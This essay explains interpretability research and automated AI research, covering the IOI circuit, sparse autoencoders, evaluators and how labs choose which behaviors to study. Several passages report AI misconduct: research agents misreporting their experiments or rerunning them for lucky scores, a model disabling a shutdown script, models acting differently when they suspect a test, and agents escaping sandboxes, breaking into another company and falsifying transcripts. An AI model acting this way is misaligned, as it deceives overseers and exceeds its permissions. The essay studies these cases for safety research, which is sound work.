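# Interpretability Tasks That Resist Automatic Scoring

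## What does interpretability research consist of, and which parts can a program score?

Interpretability is the part of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behavior by its internal computation. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the network does. Because nobody writes the resulting computation down, a network can translate or write programs without anyone knowing the steps it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for those steps inside the network. Much of its motivation is safety. Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) that tests of a model's outputs can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

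AI agents now do much of this work themselves. They improve most easily on tasks that a program can score, so it matters which parts of an interpretability project a program can score.

### The inside of a language model

Most of the networks that interpretability researchers study are language models, and nearly all of these are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the lists and adds the result to them, so at any point a list equals its starting values plus everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, a final step computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely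 the model considers it to come next.

A layer has two kinds of parts, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between positions in the text. At each position, a head gives weights to the positions up to that point (it "attends" to them) and copies information from them in proportion to those weights. The MLP works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. An activation is a number, or list of numbers, that any of these parts produces while the model processes an input. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much early interpretability research, is tiny by current standards, with 12 layers of 12 heads each, 124 million weights and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

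Activations mean nothing to a person who simply looks at them. Early researchers hoped that each neuron would stand for one concept, but many neurons respond to several unrelated ones. The usual explanation, which remains a hypothesis, is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons and let the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for features, i.e. directions in the activations that each stand for one concept. A popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Given an activation h, it computes a list z of feature strengths, most of them zero, and from z a reconstruction ĥ. In its standard form, training minimizes

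‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes the total strength of the active features, and λ sets the balance between them. One widely used dictionary for GPT-2 Small holds 24,576 features for a stream of 768 numbers. Another language model usually supplies the labels, by reading the texts on which each feature is strongest.

Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by changing it and running the model again. Ablation removes a part's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to an average value. Activation patching replaces a part's activation with the one it has on a different input. If the output moves toward the answer for that other input, the part carries information that distinguishes the two inputs. In steering, researchers add a feature's direction to the activations and check whether the text changes as they would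 expect from the feature's label. Such experiments can identify a circuit, which is a subset of parts and connections that seems to carry out one behavior.

### The indirect object identification task

The field's best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 Small continues sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 generated sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

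One can solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting what remains. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that carry out something like this procedure, working backward from the output. They mainly used path patching, a refinement of activation patching that changes only what one part of the model sends to another along chosen routes. They took the substitute activations from copies of each sentence with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the information about who is who. They first found a few heads in the last layers with a large direct effect on the logits. They then used patching to find the heads that influence those heads, and repeated this step through earlier layers. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

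| Class of heads | Role assigned by Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal a repeat |
| Previous token heads | Copy information about "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to signal the repeat by a second route |
| S-inhibition heads | Lower the name movers' attention to "John", the subject (S) |
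| Name movers | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

The last class surprised the researchers. When they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The negative name movers are also odd because they make the correct answer less likely. The researchers speculate that these heads limit the loss from confident mistakes.

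### Verifiable criteria and proxy scores

A verifiable criterion is a test that a program can run and whose result settles the researcher's question. For example, a program can check whether ablating a given name mover lowers the logit difference by running the model with and without the ablation and subtracting. A proxy score is a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of the quality they want, and it can rise while that quality stays the same. The same number can be either one, depending on the question. The logit difference settles whether GPT-2 Small prefers "Mary" to "John", but it is only a proxy when someone uses it to decide whether a circuit is the mechanism behind that preference.

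Interpretability research includes choosing which behaviors to explain, choosing the units to explain them in, proposing hypotheses, running experiments, and judging whether an explanation describes the model's real mechanism. The field has not agreed on a verifiable criterion for any of these parts except running experiments, which mostly has one.

### A project from start to finish

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) divides the reverse engineering of a network into three steps. The researcher breaks the network into parts (decomposition), forms hypotheses about what the parts do (description), and tests those hypotheses (validation). If a hypothesis fails, the researcher has to revise either it or the decomposition. In practice, someone must first choose a behavior to study, and validation involves running experiments and then judging what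 the results show.

Wang and colleagues chose IOI because it is linguistically meaningful and because an understandable procedure can solve it. A program could then measure how reliably the model does the task, though the result depends on the scoring rule. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) counted a success only when the first word GPT-2 Small produced was the right name. On their own 300 sentences they got 79.7%, well below the 99.3% that came from comparing just the two names. Both rules are easy to automate, but neither helps judge whether the task was worth a research team's effort.

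Researchers must next choose the units of their explanation. Wang and colleagues explained the behavior in terms of attention heads and left the MLPs out. Ablating any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but ablating all of them together destroyed the model's ability to do the task, so an explanation based only on heads must be incomplete. Sharkey and colleagues argue more generally that heads, like neurons, respond to several unrelated things, and that there is little reason to expect a network's computation to divide along architectural lines. Researchers who prefer SAE features can have a program measure the reconstruction error, the number of active features, and how much of the model's performance survives when reconstructions replace the original activations. Barez and colleagues caution that an SAE may reconstruct an activation well using a different process from the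 model's.

Predictive accuracy does not settle which units to use either. Moghadasi and Ghaderi trained a simple classifier to predict which sentences GPT-2 Small would fail on. It scored 0.927 using the 100 most informative SAE features and 0.929 using the raw residual stream, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The argument for SAE features is that a person can read them, which this score does not measure.

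Hypotheses often start from something a researcher notices. Wang and colleagues saw that the name mover heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object, and guessed that these heads copy whatever they attend to. A program can check whether a hypothesis refers to parts that exist and, once someone has turned it into a prediction, whether the prediction comes true. It has no comparable test for whether the hypothesis is new or worth an experiment.

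How attractive a hypothesis looks is also a poor guide. Moghadasi and Ghaderi had a program compare all 24,576 features between sentences where the model failed and sentences where it succeeded. One feature, labelled "cryptographic keys", was active in 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes. In each sentence, one of eight objects changed hands. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences where the object was "the keys", and on 19 of the 255 others. An attractive explanation was that the word activates a concept from computer security, which disrupts the handling of names.

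Programs score the experiments best. To test the copying hypothesis, Wang and colleagues calculated how often a head that attended fully to a name would rank that name among its top five outputs. The name movers did so more than 95% of the time, and an average head less than 20%. To test the explanation about the keys, Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution at every token of the 45 sentences. Accuracy should have recovered if the feature caused the failures, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%. They also repeated the whole analysis with five random seeds, each producing a new set of sentences. The model had trouble with "the keys" in every run, but the feature ranked first in only one.

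The difficulty with the word is real, but the proposed mechanism lost its support. The test removed only one feature at one layer, and nine others separated failures from successes almost as sharply, so a group of features may still contribute. Each computation had a definite answer, but two people had to think of the controls, because the program that ranked the features did not indicate that the top one might correlate with the failures without causing them.

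A program can also confirm that code runs and that a second run gives the same numbers. It is harder to establish whether the code does what the write-up claims. In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on research agents (AI systems that plan and run experiments over many steps), Tan (2025) described agents that reported ablation studies their code did not contain.

Then comes the verdict on the explanation as a whole. Wang and colleagues proposed three measures for it. For faithfulness they ablated everything outside the circuit and found that the remainder kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Minimality requires that every head in the circuit make some contribution, and every head did. Completeness is the demanding one. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the model, C for the circuit and K for any set of heads in the circuit. Then

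|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should stay small whichever K one removes, since a circuit that contains everything the model uses ought to break in the same way as the model. It did stay small for random sets and for whole classes of heads. A search that picked heads one by one to widen the gap found sets where it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit failed its discoverers' own strictest test.

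A faithfulness score alone shows little about whether a circuit is complete. A cruder circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. The cruder circuit scored better on faithfulness even though it leaves out heads the model uses.

A successful prediction gave the 26-head account some independent support. If the model works by detecting repeated names, mentioning "Mary" a second time should make it prefer the wrong name more often. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated "Mary", the share of cases in which the model preferred the wrong name rose from under 1% to 23%. They concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit, and that they do not understand what the MLPs contribute or why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

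Researchers have not agreed on a rule for turning results of this kind into a yes or a no. Barez and colleagues propose evaluating explanations along five dimensions, including completeness, stability and causal validity, but admit that the thresholds for success may lack theoretical grounding. They also note that several competing explanations can still fit all the evidence after careful testing.

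### Why judging has become the bottleneck

When Wang and colleagues did their work, people designed and interpreted each experiment, so their time limited how fast the work could go. That limit is disappearing. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that studies one component of a circuit at a time. In each round, it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses and chooses the next experiments, inventing its own test sentences when needed. Across six circuits, including IOI, it made 6,382 calls to its experimental tools, about 14 for each analysis of a component.

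Tan calls the field a "dream problem" for such agents because the experiments need only a model and some computing power, and many claims can be tested causally. He says that general-purpose coding agents could already do interpretability research on request in 2025, and that the bottleneck had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the results. In line with this, Barez and colleagues recommend that programs extract candidate features and circuits, draft explanations and run routine causal checks, while people define the scope, adjust the priorities, audit a sample of the explanations and decide what the findings mean.

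Faster experiments do not speed up those human tasks. Tan's group is therefore building a second agent to review the first. It checks whether the code follows the research plan, whether another agent can reproduce the result, and whether the finding extends to new cases. The last check has been the hardest to define, because human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalize. Tan says his group also does not know how to evaluate the reviewing agent.

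## Why does automated research depend on a reliable evaluator?

Tan's problem with the reviewing agent is a general one. An agent can try hundreds of ideas in a week, but it needs a way to tell which to keep. An evaluator is a procedure that scores research results without a person judging each one. Most demonstrations of automated AI research so far have been on problems for which someone could write an evaluator.

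### The generate-and-test loop

In the basic method, a person supplies a starting solution and an evaluator. A language model reads some of the best solutions so far and proposes many variations on them. The evaluator runs and scores each variation, and a program keeps the high-scoring ones to show the model in the next round. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the scores stop rising. The method can work even if nearly all of the model's proposals are bad, because a bad proposal uses only the resources needed to score it.

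FunSearch, a system that Google DeepMind published in 2023, used this loop on the cap set problem in mathematics. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can pick from a grid with three positions in each dimension so that no three lie on a line. The language model wrote short programs that build such sets. The evaluator ran each program, checked that no three points were on a line, and counted the points. In eight dimensions, the search found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Nobody had to judge whether an idea was promising, because the evaluator scored each program by the size of its set. The scores also registered small improvements, even when a set didn't break the record.

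AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from the same company, extends the search to larger algorithms and pieces of code. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists its improvements on mathematical and computing tasks among the results that depend on automatic scoring. Both systems need someone to write an evaluator before they can start on a problem.

A proof checker such as Lean is the clearest example of a reliable evaluator. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results, so a wrong proof fails however persuasive it looks. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post about agent runs at the research organization Arcadia Impact, suggested giving alignment agents tasks of this form, because scoring well would then be the same as doing the task. A person must still check that the formal statement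 expresses the original question. This is usually manageable for a theorem, but there is no agreed formal statement of "this circuit is the model's real mechanism".

Developers can also use a score to change the model that makes the proposals. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores each one, and training makes the better attempts more likely. A common version compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the average reward r̄ of its group:

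Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

The weight update then makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight attempts pass a test worth 1 point, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A single number also does not show which step of a long attempt went wrong. The abstract for Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method, calls this a severe bottleneck, according to the copy on ScienceToStartup. SDPO also learns from text that the evaluator returns, such as error messages.

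### Four conditions on an evaluator

An evaluator can guide an automated research loop only if it measures what the researcher wants to measure, uses few resources, returns results quickly, and stays accurate while an agent optimizes against it. An evaluator can meet some of these conditions but not others.

The first is easy to overlook because a score always looks definite. In their case studies, the Arcadia Impact researchers found that proxy metrics for alignment questions often missed the spirit of the task. The faithfulness score that was higher for the cruder IOI circuit has the same problem, although a program can compute it quickly.

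The research loop needs many scores, so the time and money spent on each one matter, and noise increases both. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Chance differences between training runs could make a useless change look helpful, so a record counted only if the average of eight runs beat the target by a set margin. For a similar contest with an image classifier, *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports scores from 200 runs of each solution. Human experts are far more expensive. Kirgis and colleagues needed days of expert time for each review and could study only two papers.

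A score that is easy to compute may still arrive too late. A company can eventually see whether a business strategy made money, but by then an agent could have tried thousands of others. Similarly, some alignment failures may appear only after a model has worked on its own for days.

The last condition concerns what happens once an agent starts pursuing the score. METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half its attempts. From the same test runs, the estimate was about 11.3 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered the measurement especially uncertain.

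### Ten measurable failures and two open questions

Two studies from August 2026 show how much difference a usable evaluator may make. Both ran agents on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten kinds of bad behavior to reduce in small open models. They included deception, flattery of the user's opinions (sycophancy) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Public benchmarks already measured all ten. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and sent it to a separate program for scoring. For each benchmark b, with a perfect score of 1, that program computed the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

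closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

It then took the geometric mean of the scores on three to five benchmarks, so agents could not win by improving on one and neglecting the others. A method that closed half the gap on two of three benchmarks and none of it on the third scored zero, whereas its ordinary average would have been one third.

Chen and colleagues added further protections for the score. The agents never saw the test questions, and for each failure the researchers kept one benchmark secret from them. A monitor read the code before training and blocked banned shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. A method also failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

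The agents improved the scores on all ten failures, and the top method also beat the untrained model on every secret benchmark. For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to pass it. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

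The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents could do so many times. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so luck probably contributed to it. The study does show that agents can search quickly when they get a score for each attempt. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as agents that chose their own, so human guidance added nothing measurable.

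Even this evaluator had gaps. The monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. The check on general abilities was also loose. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but the methods passed because the test was too small to distinguish drops of that size from noise.

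Kirgis and colleagues chose problems that had no such score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers, so it could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data has changed in character. The agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, and GPUs for experiments to write a paper fit for a leading AI conference. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the result.

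The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, and then presented the failures as findings. In the second paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside a model and concluded that no such signal could work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

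Comparing the two studies does not isolate the effect of an evaluator, because they set different tasks. Chen and colleagues asked for an improvement over an untrained model, while Kirgis and colleagues asked for a publishable discovery, which would be harder under any scoring. Two papers are also a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same way. A larger study at Carnegie Mellon University offers some support. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026) reports that 114 of 135 AI-written papers had integrity defects and that none met all the criteria scientists had set.

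Kirgis and colleagues also gave the agents AI reviewers as a substitute evaluator. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and its complaints overlapped with those the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. When an outside review tool was more generous, they gave its verdict too much weight. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well as the agents' own. The results therefore don't show that AI reviewers can already judge research, or that the agents' response was the only problem.

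### When the score is not the obstacle

If the lack of a good evaluator were the only limit on automated research, agents that had one should match human researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested something close to this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents had to invent a language-model training method that beat a strong existing baseline. Epoch compared their results with SDPO, a method that human researchers had developed and that the two models in the main test had never seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

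GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training considerably, and at equal training time the part of it that counted achieved only 15% of SDPO's gain. Claude Fable 5 claimed that its technique improved performance, but it didn't. Both models had rerun nearly identical training to benefit from random variation, and they barely mentioned this in their write-ups, if at all. The researchers had to read the transcripts to find out how meaningful the scores were.

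Lack of a good idea was only part of the problem. The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, yet they still fell short of its results. Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but gave up after several bad experiments. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, using a partial reimplementation. The test covers only one human invention, and Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Still, on this task, having a measurable goal was not enough for the models to match the paper's results.

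In the Prime Intellect experiment, 18 models worked with the same evaluator. The starting recipe took 3,290 training steps to reach the target, and the human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, while GPT-5.5 closed 8.1%. Most models found similar ideas but tested them differently. Weaker models rejected an idea after one run, or treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the recipe had changed. Even when an evaluator scores every run correctly, the agent still has to decide which runs are worth making and how to interpret a disappointing result.

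Fable 5 did very well on this task but made no real gain on Epoch AI's, although both had a score. The most likely reason is that the training contest rewards many small adjustments, each of which shows up in the step count. No run by any model produced a fundamentally new method. Epoch AI's task required a new technique, and the score gave little guidance until an agent had one. Interpretability includes both kinds of work, since tuning an SAE is like the training contest and finding a better unit of analysis is like Epoch AI's task.

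### How research fields differ in what people can check

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues that some research is harder to automate because it is harder to evaluate. If people can tell good work from bad, they can train a model on that judgment, or at least keep adjusting the system until its work improves. He divides research into three kinds by how it can be evaluated. In "number go up" work, a quantity such as prediction error measures success. In normal science, researchers ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but further experiments can correct a wrong answer. In conceptual research, which for Carlsmith includes philosophy and forecasts of the far future, people rely on thought and argument, and no later result shows who was right.

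Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the first two, because people have a good record of judging empirical science. He worries most about conceptual research, where experts disagree for decades. He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using large amounts of it to build better ways of evaluating the rest.

A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* objected that normal science also depends heavily on conceptual work, so empirical feedback alone would not produce a good automated scientist unless conceptual skill happened to develop along with it. Carlsmith's categories partly answer this, because they classify work by how people can check the result, not by the thinking that produced it. An experiment may take deep thought to design and still have an outcome that anyone can verify. But the objection still applies to choosing experiments, which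 is where the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study went wrong.

A different challenge comes from *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent intends to deceive them. The danger lies in combining many results that are each slightly wrong in the same direction. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a forum version of the argument, traces such shared errors to agents that have the same weights and training data, to common methods, and to the biases of the people supervising them. A standard formula shows why more research would not help much. If n results each have an error with variance σ², and any two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

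σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ²

The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second approaches ρσ². With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred results are about as informative as five independent ones. Carlsmith's plan depends on large volumes of automated work, so it also depends on finding errors the agents share.

Carlsmith would evaluate the process that produces research as well as the finished work, much as people trust a colleague's result partly because they know how the colleague works. When the researcher is an AI, this means studying how it behaves on tasks with known answers and looking inside its network for signs of whether it is trying to do good work. Interpretability would provide the evidence from inside the network, and Carlsmith expects automated interpretability to be useful for this. An unreliable evaluator of interpretability research would therefore weaken one of the tools that people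 hope to use on research they cannot check directly.

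## Can a score decide which behaviors deserve explaining?

Researchers have often chosen to explain behaviors that are easy to state and test. With IOI, for example, a program can generate the test sentences and check the answers. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes the IOI circuit as very complex for such a simple behavior.

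The choice matters because explaining a simple behavior in a small model may not help with the behaviors that worry people in large ones. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues report that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers). They consider GPT-2 Small so far from current models that a researcher can easily study quirks that don't generalize. GPT-2 Small's trouble with "the keys" may be one such quirk.

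Part of the gap is technical. GPT-2 Small picks the name in a single pass through its layers, so researchers can patch an activation and compare the two runs directly. A reasoning model picks each token partly at random, and every later token depends on that pick, so one small change can send the whole text in another direction. A companion post from Google DeepMind describes a method that works on the written text instead. Researchers stop the model just before a sentence s and just after it, let it finish 100 times from each point, and compare how often it reaches the right answer:

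importance(s) = P(correct | text up to and including s) − P(correct | text before s)

The method finds the sentences that matter. Explaining what the network computes while it writes them takes further work.

### Why no test settles importance

A program can rank behaviors by importance only if someone has defined importance, and the definition depends on the purpose of the research. A team that wants to catch deceptive models will care about how a model hides information, while an engineer who wants a better architecture may learn more from how a model copies a name. They could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about what to study next.

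Even researchers with the same aim have to choose a behavior long before they know whether explaining it will be useful. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford University website, credits the discovery of induction heads, one of the classes of head in the IOI circuit, with improvements to state space models, an alternative to the transformer. Anyone scoring that research at the outset would have had to predict those improvements. The essay lists several such successes, but it leaves out the behaviors that researchers explained to no effect, so it can't show how often this kind of work is useful. When a project produces nothing useful, its researchers may have chosen the wrong behavior, had weak tools, or stopped too soon.

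### What frequency, severity, surprise and tractability miss

Researchers can still score behaviors on qualities that seem related to importance. Frequency is the easiest to compute. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier*, researchers can estimate how often models misbehave more accurately by replaying real conversations and simulating deployments. But a rare behavior can do great damage, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested.

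Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, recounts that in 2025 Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misaligned actions, meaning ones its developers would not want. The model took none of them, but it said it suspected a test in over 80% of the scenarios. Researchers then steered its activations away from directions that seemed to represent this suspicion. Misaligned actions appeared in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most settings gave between 0 and 5%, and steering in random directions had no such effect. Ranking behaviors by their frequency in the original test would have put misaligned actions last, because the model took none. The corrected figure is also uncertain. Google DeepMind points out that the steering might have introduced misaligned concepts of its own, although the team doubts that it did.

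Scoring behaviors by severity of harm would put rare but dangerous cases first, but people often can't judge how serious a behavior is until they know its cause. Google DeepMind studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving math problems in a computer environment that would shut it down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused about which of two conflicting instructions took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown had absolute priority, the model always complied. This harmless explanation may not apply to every model, since another group found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted.

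Anthropic's definition of misalignment has the same difficulty. The August 2026 version, which thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, depends partly on what "a reasonable person with full understanding of the situation" would find objectionable. According to the definition, this understanding might require interpretability tools that do not exist yet. Someone using the definition to decide what to investigate would first need the results of the investigation.

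Surprise is attractive to scientists because an unexpected behavior may expose a gap in their theories. If a theory gave a behavior the probability p, a program could compute its surprise in bits:

surprise = −log₂ p

A behavior with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would score about 10 bits, and one with even odds would score 1. Theories of language models rarely provide such probabilities, so a person or another model would have to guess them. Surprise can also be a poor guide to importance. In Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts, Google DeepMind found expressions of frustration such as "My trust in reality is fading". The phrase is startling, but it may not reflect anything that affects the model's actions. Researchers had predicted evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) for years before they saw clear cases in 2025, so it would have scored low, even though it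 undermined the safety tests of a leading model.

Tractability measures how likely researchers are to succeed with the tools they have. They can't ignore it, but if they rely on it to rank behaviors, they will keep returning to ones like indirect object identification (IOI). Tractability also changes quickly, for reasons unrelated to a behavior's importance. For example, evaluation awareness became much easier to study once models showed it strongly.

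Tractability also depends on access to the model. In July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked from about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had partly falsified. They could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. Henry searched the 91-page METR report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. Few behaviors deserved an explanation more, yet this one would have scored close to zero on tractability.

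### A ranking that depends on its weights

Since each score misses something, one might naturally combine them. Suppose a team scores two behaviors from 0 to 10 on each quality. One is choosing the right name in IOI, and the other is covering up an action the developers had prohibited. The numbers are invented.

| Quality | Choosing the right name | Covering up a prohibited action |
|---|---|---|
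| Frequency | 8 | 3 |
| Severity | 1 | 8 |
| Surprise | 3 | 6 |
| Tractability | 9 | 3 |

With four weights that add up to 1, the combined score is

S = w_F × frequency + w_H × severity + w_S × surprise + w_T × tractability

If each weight is 0.25, choosing the name (IOI) scores 5.25 and the cover-up scores 5.00, so the team studies IOI. If the team raises the weight on severity to 0.40 and gives the other three qualities 0.20 each, IOI drops to 4.4, the cover-up rises to 5.6, and the order reverses. When the other three qualities share the remaining weight equally, the two behaviors tie at a severity weight of 8/29, or about 0.276, so raising that weight from 0.25 to just 0.28 is enough to change which behavior the team studies.

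A formula without weights still involves judgment. If the team multiplies the four scores instead of adding them, choosing the name gets 216 and the cover-up gets 432, so the cover-up ranks higher. The team could also fit the weights to experienced researchers' past choices, but a program would then reproduce those researchers' priorities, including their preference for behaviors that were easy to study.

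### How two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to understand whole networks and now choose behaviors mainly for their relevance to safety. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described how the team chooses projects in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team starts with everything that might help artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can) go well. It narrows that list to the problems that seem essential, then to those where interpretability researchers have an advantage, and finally to those it can study on current models. A program could help with the last step by checking whether a model reliably shows a behavior, but the earlier steps depend on forecasts of how AGI will develop and what will go wrong.

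Once Google DeepMind has chosen a problem, it uses measurable tasks to check whether the work is making progress. Researchers can also follow their curiosity, provided they begin in an area where useful findings seem likely, such as reasoning models or misbehavior in real use. The team admits that judging which areas qualify is fuzzy and subjective. Researchers explore freely for about two weeks and then look for an objective test of what they found. If they can't find one, they should generally move on, and they should extend the deadline only once. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the team's proposal, objects that it doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking the problem they cared about.

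A strict deadline can also end a good project. Google DeepMind describes work supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that started from the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a chatbot is. The researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. This suggested practical tests, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to manipulate. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful at the end of a project but not very helpful during it. DeepMind thinks his team can work this way because it gets early access to new models and has unusually good research taste. This explains the team's success but doesn't give others a rule to apply, because taste is judgment about which ideas to pursue.

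Anthropic announced its own change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to focus mainly on a long-term attempt to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now focuses on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research on how models think and generalize. Its priorities include monitoring misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior.

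Events drove much of this change. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. People who read only a model's written reasoning can therefore miss more of what it is doing. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide prohibited actions. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" at the time, which Lindsey considers a natural question for interpretability.

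Google DeepMind wants its research to produce results within about ten years, with extra weight on the next two to five, while much of Anthropic's work now has a horizon of 18 months at most. A team's horizon affects how it ranks behaviors, much as the weight on severity does in the example above. The shorter the horizon, the more the ranking favors behaviors that have already caused trouble over those that future models may show.

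### The case for curiosity and complete understanding

Some researchers think this emphasis on usefulness will make the field miss its most important discoveries. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is almost impossible to foresee how a major breakthrough will help. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before developing them, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous.

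Google DeepMind accepts that the greatest insights may come from undirected work, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. It still expects such work to be overrepresented, because researchers enjoy it. Neither side has counted how often each approach succeeds. Newton and Darwin were chosen as examples because they succeeded, so they show that curiosity can lead to breakthroughs but not how often.

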